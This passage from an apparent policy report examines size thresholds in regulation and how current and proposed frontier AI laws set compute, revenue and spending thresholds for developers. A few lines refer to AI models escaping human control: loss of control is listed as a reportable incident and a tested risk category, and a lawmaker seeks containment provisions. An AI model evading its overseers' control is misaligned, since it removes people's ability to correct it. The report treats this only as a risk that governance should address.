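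Much of the pilot took place in simulations or on existing data, so it exposed patients to far less risk than a live trial would have. The companies still needed the usual approval before selling their products. The published results are mostly lessons about evidence, such as how to check an AI system's explanations and monitor the system after sale. Those lessons could reduce uncertainty for later applicants, but they do not show that participants reached the market sooner or that patients benefited.

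The sandbox in the EU's new medicines law has no results yet, because the main regulation does not apply until late 2028. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal reserved it for medicines that could not be developed under existing rules, and only if the feature causing the difficulty would improve the product or patients' access to it. The EMA would recommend each sandbox, and the Commission would approve a time-limited plan. Officials could suspend or end the sandbox if a health risk emerged. This design would help firms of any size with very unusual treatments, but would do little for a small firm with a conventional drug.

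### Four conditions for a sandbox

These cases suggest that a sandbox is a reasonable way to relax rules when four conditions hold:

- **Few users:** a fault can reach only a small number of people.
- **Capped losses:** there is a limit to the harm each person can suffer, and someone can pay for it.
- **A visible outcome:** problems show up before the trial ends.
- **A way to stop:** the firm or regulator can end the trial without leaving customers stranded.

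The transfers to South Africa met all four conditions. The firm could send only a limited volume, a refund guarantee covered lost money, everyone knew within an hour whether a payment had arrived, and the exit plan allowed the firm to stop taking new transfers. Underwriting insurance is a worse fit because a single claim can be far larger than the premium and may arrive years after a six-month trial has ended.

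The TGN1412 drug trial in London showed that limiting the number of users is not enough. Upstart's lending met the fourth condition, since the company could change its model or stop using it, but failed the first. Discrimination is also hard for any single borrower to see, because it shows up only in comparisons of approval rates across many applicants.

The first and third conditions can therefore conflict. If a fault harms one customer in 1,000, a trial with 200 customers has only an 18 per cent chance of revealing at least one case. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 customers.

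## Do size thresholds help small firms grow or keep them small?

If a small firm that outgrows an exemption takes on the whole duty at once, growing slightly past the threshold can lower its profit. Economists call such a threshold a notch. One sign that firms are avoiding a notch is bunching, a surplus of firms just below the threshold. Researchers have found bunching in American and French company data, though much of it in France turned out to be false reporting.

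### A worked example

Suppose a duty costs 1 million a year and applies to every firm with annual sales of 50 million or more. Each firm's profit before the duty is 20 per cent of its sales. A firm that sells just under 50 million earns about 10 million. If it sells 52 million, it earns 10.4 million before the duty and 9.4 million after it. It has to sell 55 million to earn 10 million again, so a firm that would otherwise sell between 50 and 55 million earns more by staying just under 50 million.

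The firm would avoid a wider range of sizes if its last sales were less profitable than its average sale, as they often are. If it earned only 10 per cent on sales beyond 50 million, it would avoid every size between 50 million and 60 million.

A gradual schedule removes the notch. Suppose the cost rose evenly from nothing at 50 million of sales to 1 million at 70 million. Each extra million of sales would then bring in 200,000 of profit and add 50,000 of cost, so growth would always raise profit, though by a little less than before. Two steps of 500,000, at 50 and 60 million, would help less. Firms would avoid the 2.5 million range just above each step, but none would give up more than 2.5 million of sales. Fees and inspections can increase gradually with sales, but a clinical trial can't, because a firm has to run all of it or none.

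A grace period helps firms that are growing quickly. Suppose a firm has sales of 52 million and grows by 10 per cent a year. If the duty starts two years late, the firm first pays when its sales are 63 million and it earns 11.6 million after the cost, so it has no reason to limit its growth. A firm that expects to stay at 52 million gets two years without the cost and then faces the same choice as before.

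Averaging helps a firm with one unusually good year. If its sales over three years are 46, 47 and 54 million, a rule based on a single year would make it better off turning away orders in the third year. Under a three-year average, its sales count as 49 million, so it stays exempt and can accept the orders. The drawback of both remedies is that a fast-growing firm stays under light rules for longer, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

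### American companies near the disclosure thresholds

Several American disclosure rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) studied three such thresholds in *Regulatory costs of being public*. Until 2008, companies below $25 million could disclose less. Those below $75 million did not need an outside auditor's opinion on their internal controls, and emerging growth companies lose their temporary relief at $700 million.

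For each threshold, Ewens and colleagues compared companies' floats in years when the rule applied with their floats in years when it did not. The number of companies fell sharply just above each threshold only when the rule applied. In a 2022 working version of the study, they estimated that some companies kept their floats below $75 million when they would otherwise have had floats of up to about $95 million. For the $700 million threshold, the corresponding upper figure was about $838 million.

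The companies did this mainly by paying more money out to shareholders and borrowing to replace it. Too much debt is expensive, and the further a company is above the threshold, the more it has to borrow to get below. At some size, the extra debt costs as much as the rules, so a company gains nothing by avoiding them. The study used existing estimates of the cost of excess debt to work out what the rules cost a company of that size.

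By this method, each set of rules cost companies near its threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent of their market value. For the median listed company, the total was 4.3 per cent, or from 2.1 to 6.3 per cent depending on how the estimates are extended to companies of other sizes. These percentages combine the costs of all future years into one sum. They are net of any benefit to the company, such as cheaper capital, but leave out benefits to everyone else.

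Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to overstate their costs, so inferring those costs from behaviour avoids relying on their own figures. *Watch What They Do*, by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, used bunching to estimate what the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, cost banks. It found that the costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks had reported.

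The thresholds do not seem to have kept American companies small in any important sense. The working version of the paper found no change in investment or other operations among companies that bunched just below them. These companies did have smaller public floats and more debt, which makes a company more fragile, and they were more likely to release bad news in the quarter when the float is measured.

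The avoidance may not last long either. According to Columbia Business School, Ewens expects companies to cross the thresholds eventually, because managing the float takes effort and they want to grow. The cost of the rules explained only about 7 per cent of the decline in new listings. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found that bunching at the $75 million threshold was only modest and had almost disappeared by 2010 to 2015.

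### The French 50-employee threshold

In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must, among other duties, share some of its profits with its workers and set up a works council, through which staff are consulted on how the firm is run. These are labour rules, so they show how firms behave at a threshold but not what a safety licence costs.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the sizes of French manufacturers to estimate the effect of these duties. In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but the French data showed too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above. The paper estimated that firms that would otherwise have had between 50 and 58 workers stopped at 49, and that the duties cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

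It put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most. Small firms gained because they were exempt from the duties and because the duties reduced larger firms' demand for workers, which held wages down.

Little of this loss comes from firms stopping at 49 workers. With fully flexible wages, having workers in the wrong firms cost only 0.02 per cent of GDP. Nearly all of the remaining 1.3 per cent was larger firms' spending on compliance, which is a loss only if the rules benefit nobody. Garicano and colleagues found no sign that workers accepted lower pay in return for the protections, but acknowledged that the rules might have wider benefits, such as fewer accidents. The higher figure of 3.4 per cent is mainly due to unemployment when wages cannot fall far enough.

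Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, asked whether the threshold also discourages innovation. A smaller share of firms innovated just below 50 employees. Firms generally innovated more when demand grew in their export markets, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The study estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, equivalent to cutting annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

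The threshold affected only minor patents. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a firm with a big enough idea expects to grow well past 50 employees, where the extra profit easily covers the cost of the duties. A small improvement might take it only to 52 employees, where the extra profit might not cover that cost.

### Did firms stay small or only report that they had?

French firms state their number of employees on their tax returns, but the tax authority neither checks nor uses the figure. Payroll records are much harder to falsify, because they list each worker. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the two sources. The spike in the number of firms at 49 employees appeared in the tax returns but not in the payroll records. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent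 at the threshold.

Under-reporting the number of employees on the tax return also helped firms avoid the labour rules, because that figure was often the only one unions and employees could see. About 25 per cent of firms that declared just under 50 employees had a works council, compared with 60 per cent of those that declared just over. When firms were grouped by actual size, the share with a works council showed almost no jump at 50. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others, so the threshold let them escape the duties without keeping them small.

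Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reporting could explain much, because France had 2,190 inspectors and investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as one would expect if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But investment per worker also looks higher when a firm underreports its workforce. The payroll comparison is stronger evidence because it measures the misreporting directly.

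This weakens the French cost estimates. As Askenazy and colleagues point out, such studies generally use the sizes firms declare and assume that firms above 50 employees obey the rules. If many do not, the rules cost less than estimated. The threshold may still have some real effect, since false reporting does not obviously explain why firms just below it responded less to new export demand.

A newer study for the French government's policy institute, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), also found a small effect on growth. In payroll data from 2015 to 2022, firms did not cluster just below 50 employees, but there were about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a smooth distribution would predict, and firms in this range grew slightly more slowly. If all the extra firms had crossed the threshold, France would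 have had 13 to 15 per cent more firms with at least 50 employees. The researchers call the effect modest, and something other than the threshold could have caused it.

### Splitting a firm in two

A firm can also stay below a threshold by dividing itself. If a company with 60 employees splits into two companies of 30, neither reaches a threshold of 50, although the owner and the business are the same. Lawmakers usually respond by counting affiliates together, as the FDA does for its small-business fee waiver. A typical rule counts a firm together with every company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controlling owner, so the two halves again count as 60 employees.

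In France, a court ruling or an agreement can treat linked companies as a single "economic and social unit" and add up their staff for some duties. To see whether firms split up to avoid size thresholds, Mikayelyan and colleagues followed independent firms for three years and measured the share that became part of a group. That share rose steadily with firm size, with no jump near 50 employees. The rule on linked companies may have deterred firms from splitting, but the study could not test what would have happened without it.

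Affiliate rules don't stop a firm from giving work to contractors it does not own. Mikayelyan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that French industrial firms did this between 1984 and 2003 to avoid the thresholds. The rules can also overstate a firm's size. A start-up whose majority owner is an investment fund could lose its exemption because the fund controls other companies, even if those companies share no staff, products or money with the start-up.

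### A five-year grace period

In 2020, France gave firms that reach 50 employees a much longer grace period. Before then, a firm had to comply within a year of having had 50 employees for at least 12 months in the previous three years. Now many of the duties begin only after five consecutive years at or above the threshold, and one calendar year below it restarts the count. A firm could therefore have 60 employees for four years, drop to 49 for one, and begin another five years without those duties.

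Some deputies in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, proposed three years instead and warned that firms would plan around the longer period. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that the change had no visible effect on growth by 2022. Firms near the threshold grew faster after the change, but so did firms far from it, so a strong job market is the likelier cause. The pandemic also makes these years hard to interpret.

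A grace period of this length would be dangerous in a safety rule, because a product can reach millions of people in less than five years. A shorter one could still give a firm time to hire staff and prepare its evidence. The regulator could also apply the most urgent duties, such as reporting accidents, immediately and delay only the expensive paperwork.

### When is a threshold worth having?

The firms that bunch may be few compared with those the exemption helps, even though bunching is easy to see on a graph. Ewens and colleagues estimated that in the mid-1990s disclosure rules cost a company with a $10 million float 10.5 per cent of its operating earnings, compared with 0.13 per cent for one with a $1 billion float. An exemption greatly benefits the smaller company, even if some larger companies take on too much debt in order to qualify.

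Light duties also cause little distortion. French firms take on a few extra duties at 10 employees, such as more frequent social-security payments and a higher training tax. Garicano and colleagues found that these cost almost nothing in most industries, and that adding this threshold to their model barely changed the estimated losses.

In the worked example, suppose that 1,000 firms end up below the threshold, including 30 that would otherwise have sold between 50 and 55 million. The exemption saves the 1,000 firms a total of 1 billion a year. If the 30 firms are spread evenly across the range, they each give up an average of 2.5 million in sales and 500,000 in profit, for a combined profit loss of 15 million. The exemption is therefore worth having if the duty would have prevented less than 985 million of harm a year at the 1,000 firms, before counting the cost of policing the threshold.

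To judge a real exemption, a regulator would need to know how many firms it covers and what complying would cost them, and to estimate the harm that the duty would have prevented among them. It would also need to measure how much output and innovation is lost when firms hold back to stay exempt, using records that firms cannot easily falsify. Such records matter for any trait that a law relies on, including the revenue and training compute that some AI laws use.

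The American and French studies focus on costs, and none measures that harm. Askenazy and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate each rule's benefits before judging its overall effect. For a safety rule, average harm per firm is also a poor guide when one firm can cause most of the harm, as the New England Compounding Center did among compounding pharmacies.

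## Which frontier AI developers do current laws and bills exempt?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. The laws in force require developers to publish and report information, and the European law also requires some developers to reduce risks. Several proposals in Congress would let the government or a court stop a dangerous model. The US government had no such law in June 2026, when it restricted two models and persuaded a company to limit the launch of a third. The American rules exempt almost every ordinary AI start-up, but they also exempt or lightly regulate some companies that have billions to spend.

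### Permission without a licensing law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed the government. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

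Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

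The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls this de facto licensing. It accepts that no single step amounts to a licence and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that the government in effect decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when everyone else could. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies could hardly treat a request as optional. The think tank also warns that a president could use this power to favour friendly companies, because Congress has set no standard and the public cannot see the rules.

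The description fits the launch of GPT-5.6 well, because OpenAI held back a finished product until the government agreed. The twelve-day wait was short compared with the wait for a medicine's approval, but a company seeking that approval, unlike OpenAI, can read the test it has to pass.

The government has not published the August framework, so nobody outside the government and the companies involved can check whether it exempts small firms. The think tank describes the covered models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. That would exempt a small firm unless its model was that advanced, but the actual text may differ. Until the text is published, a small developer cannot find out whether it is covered or what evidence to prepare.

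### Europe's two compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act has the lowest thresholds of any of these schemes. The European Commission's guidelines normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers who release a model free and open-source are exempt from most of the documentation.

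The heavier tier begins above 10^25 FLOP and is for models with systemic risk, meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer's revenue and headcount don't affect which tier a model falls into.

A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is not dangerous. The Commission can also move a model below that threshold into the heavier tier, and it can change the threshold. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. These are strong powers over models already on sale, but developers do not need permission to launch.

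The EU AI Act tells officials to offer small firms simpler ways to comply. In 2026 the EU extended several of its concessions for small firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees, though most of these apply to AI systems for high-risk uses such as recruitment. A firm of ten people that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have less paperwork than Google, but it would still have to test the model and reduce its risks. Medicines regulators treat small firms in much the same way.

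### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must all publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

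Anthropic endorsed the law and praised it for exempting smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. The law still imposes some duties on smaller companies, but its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing that penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally defined large developers by their spending on computing power. Lawmakers amended it to match California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

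Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with the California and New York laws, which also emphasize writing and publishing safety frameworks. Such laws resemble disclosure rules for share offerings much more than drug approval. The state learns how the developer plans to handle a risk, but does not decide before the model goes on sale whether the plan is good enough.

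### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each higher tier carries all the duties of the ones below.

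| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
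| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), with a report at least every six months |

The compute total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial training, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and the loss of control over a model, even if nobody is harmed. The bill defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

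The bill's registration requirement is its closest equivalent to a licence for developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contact details and paid a fee. But the bill does not let the official who receives the statement refuse it because a model is unsafe. Makers of low-risk medical devices, such as tongue depressors, register with the FDA on similar terms. The only licences in the bill are for the IVOs.

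In the yearly audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, whereas the IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer in the middle tier could therefore pass its audit with a weak framework, as long as the framework met the minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set.

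A developer in the lowest tier must include in its public report any assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its framework. But it does not need to have a framework, so the report could contain little more than a release date, a list of languages and the intended uses.

### Why both revenue and spending matter

Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill leaves smaller innovators free to build because it ties coverage to substantial investment in research and development (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But a company must also pass the revenue test to enter the middle tier, so one that spends billions on research before selling anything stays in the lowest tier.

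*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, mentions Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which may be such a company. Investors valued the laboratory at $32 billion although it had not sold a product. SSI has not disclosed whether it has spent $1 billion or trained a model above the compute threshold, so its tier is unclear.

The revenue test is still much easier to meet than California's. It adds up three years of sales, so $50 million is less than $17 million a year, compared with $500 million in one year under SB 53. It also takes effect sooner. A developer that had already spent $2 billion on AI, started selling a model on 1 January and earned $100 million a month would meet the revenue test at the next monthly check, on 1 February. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. In California it would not count as large until the following January.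 Both delays are much shorter than the five years France gives a growing firm, but a popular model can reach millions of users during either one.

Like the FDA's small-business rule, the bill counts affiliates together, but it defines them only as companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might exclude a parent that owns a laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue would not count towards the laboratory's total. This is probably a drafting error, which Congress could easily correct.

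The bill's maximum penalties do not vary with a developer's size. A developer in any tier could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to publish a report or give notice of an incident, though a court could impose a smaller penalty on a small company.

### Emergency orders

Every frontier developer would be subject to emergency orders, including those in the lowest tier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would run as follows:

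1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with a full written finding.
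4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding on the facts each time.

The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Before the final order was issued, it could challenge a provisional order there only by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to 10 years.

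A small laboratory with one model could lose all its sales for 135 days before the first renewal, while a larger rival might have other products to sell. Exempting the small laboratory would still be hard to justify, because the Secretary can act only against a danger that would be just as serious if a large company had caused it. In effect, the bill gives smaller developers lighter routine duties but applies the same emergency power to all developers.

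The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government used that ground to justify an action like the one against Mythos and Fable, the action would need written reasons and face court review. This protection applies only to models above 10^26 operations. A developer just below the threshold would avoid all the bill's duties, but the government could still use export controls against it without following the new procedure.

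### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill would require the Commerce Department to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The department would have to set them to include only developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. But it could only raise the thresholds, not lower them.

A higher threshold makes sense if models that once seemed dangerous prove harmless, or if inflation pushes small companies into a heavier tier. Better algorithms can justify a lower threshold, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could bring it under the rules, whereas the European Commission could lower its threshold or add that model to the heavier tier.

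According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would also prevent states from imposing their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk. This ban targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, and covers developers of any AI model, including those too small for the federal rules. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

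Some companies would therefore face lighter duties than they do now. For example, California requires a developer that has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and earned $600 million last year to publish a safety framework. If that developer has spent $900 million on AI over three years, the federal bill would put it in the lowest tier, for those that have spent less than $1 billion, and would override the Californian duty.

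The bill has moved slowly. In August another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

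### Anthropic's two proposals

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework with a wider scope than the FRONTIER Act. It would cover developers whose models require more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with no customers could therefore still be covered because of its spending. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also suggested adding a test of capabilities, since the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall.

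Covered developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic offered several options for dealing with dangerous models: an agency might fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court.

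A confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress uses the last of these options. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them.

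Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, objected that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. The criticism is strong because Anthropic had warned of the same danger in its June framework, and had suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign them to developers at random. Anthropic had also said in June that Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. After several days of criticism, the company told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

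Requiring a court's approval would make political favouritism harder, and the secrecy around the summer's export controls suggests there is reason to want that protection. But it would also slow the government down in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are meant to balance the two concerns by letting the Secretary act first and justify the decision within weeks.

### The Senate talks

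Senators have discussed a bill that could come closer to licensing. It would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers could appeal to a federal court. Companies would have to demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

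Whether this amounts to licensing depends on when a company would have to demonstrate its precautions. The bill would work like drug approval if the company had to convince the government before every release, but would be nearer to the FRONTIER Act if it could launch unless the government objected. The negotiators have not published a text, so neither the timing nor any exemptions can be checked. The only reported detail about the bill's scope is that it would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities.

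On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. In October the committee's most senior Democrat proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' gains in the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, though the differences between state laws would remain.

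### Four developers compared

Four hypothetical companies show how much the choice of threshold matters. Each offers its model in Europe and across the United States, and the comparison assumes that all the schemes are fully in force.

- **The established lab** trained its largest model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Over three years it has earned $20 billion and spent $25 billion on AI.
- **The pre-revenue lab** used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has spent $3 billion over three years, half of it in the past year, and has earned $3 million from a small trial.
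- **The efficient lab** trained one of the world's leading models with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It earned $800 million from AI last year and $1.2 billion over three years, during which it spent $2.5 billion.
- **The start-up** has 20 staff and a specialised language model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. It has earned $6 million and spent $20 million.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework |
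|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | Heavier tier | Heavier tier | Very large | Covered |
| Pre-revenue lab | Heavier tier | Lighter tier | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Efficient lab | Heavier tier | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Start-up | Basic tier | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

New York's revenue test would likewise keep the pre-revenue lab out of the heavier tier, and its compute threshold would exempt the efficient lab. The start-up's exemptions are the easiest to defend. It has no duties under the American schemes, and in Europe it must document its model and explain its training data but need not assess systemic risk.

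The pre-revenue lab gets lighter treatment in California and under the FRONTIER Act, even though it could easily afford to meet stricter requirements. If a framework, an audit and registration cost it $10 million, that would be a third of 1 per cent of what it has already spent. Bradford's case for exempting small firms hardly applies to this lab, because revenue is a poor measure of size in an industry where companies raise billions before they sell anything. If the FRONTIER Act dropped its revenue test, the lab would move into the middle tier.

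The efficient lab would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act even if its revenue were ten times as high, because it has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If the established lab trained its next model with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would still be a very large developer because of its earlier model, but it would not have to publish a report on the new model or cover it in its framework. Lowering the bill's compute threshold to 10^25 operations would close both gaps and put the efficient lab in the middle tier.

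## Does a small AI developer pose a small risk?

Lawmakers who exempt small AI developers usually assume that a model needs a lot of training compute before it can cause catastrophic harm, and that only a large company can pay for it. If both assumptions are true, a compute threshold exempts small firms without exempting any dangerous models. Evidence from 2026 has weakened the first assumption. The second still seems to hold for the most capable models, but other firms can come close to matching those models within months or adapt a model that someone else has trained.

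### Why lawmakers count operations

A regulator can put a medical device in a risk class because the maker declares its purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so lawmakers needed something else to measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for training compute. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, though performance sometimes jumps unexpectedly. A developer can estimate the figure before training, so it knows which duties will apply, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Large training runs usually need specialised chips, which makes them hard to hide. They also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers.

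Pistillo and colleagues recommended using a compute threshold only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, with some way of updating it. They did not claim that compute measures danger precisely, and they warned that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, no known model had reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, and about 20 appeared to exceed Europe's threshold of 10^25.

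### Frontier models below the American threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that many took considerably less and that the figures include the later stages of training.

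Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. He added that relying on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He expects a 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

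A commenter who replied to backslashN guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were exceptions that had used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under Californian law, though it would not have to publish reports on its smaller models. A company that made only the smaller models would be exempt. The efficient lab in the comparison of laws, which trained a leading model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, is therefore realistic.

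The disclosure does not show that a small firm could have built these models. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That money also pays for serving customers and for experiments to find out which training methods work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the value of those experiments:

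progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, a firm with equally productive researchers but a hundredth of the research compute would progress at about an eighth of the speed. With a hundredth of both, it would progress at a hundredth of the speed. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula helps explain how a company can need enormous resources to discover a method and then use it in a fairly cheap training run. A competitor that learns the method can avoid most of the cost of discovery.

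### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A given level of performance then needs only a sixth as much training compute a year later. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the number of years *n* until it takes only *C* is:

n = log(10^26 / C) / log 6

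This gives 1.3 years for 10^25 FLOP and 2.6 years for 10^24. The table also includes slower and faster rates, and the 5 × 10^23 FLOP that the hypothetical 20-person start-up used for its specialised model.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to 10^25 | Years to 10^24 | Years to 5 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 12 times | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

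SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, paired its threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million. At that price, 5 × 10^23 operations would cost $500,000. At the sixfold rate, the cost of reaching the same capability would fall from $100 million to $500,000 in about three years, and the start-up, which had already spent $20 million, could then afford the training run.

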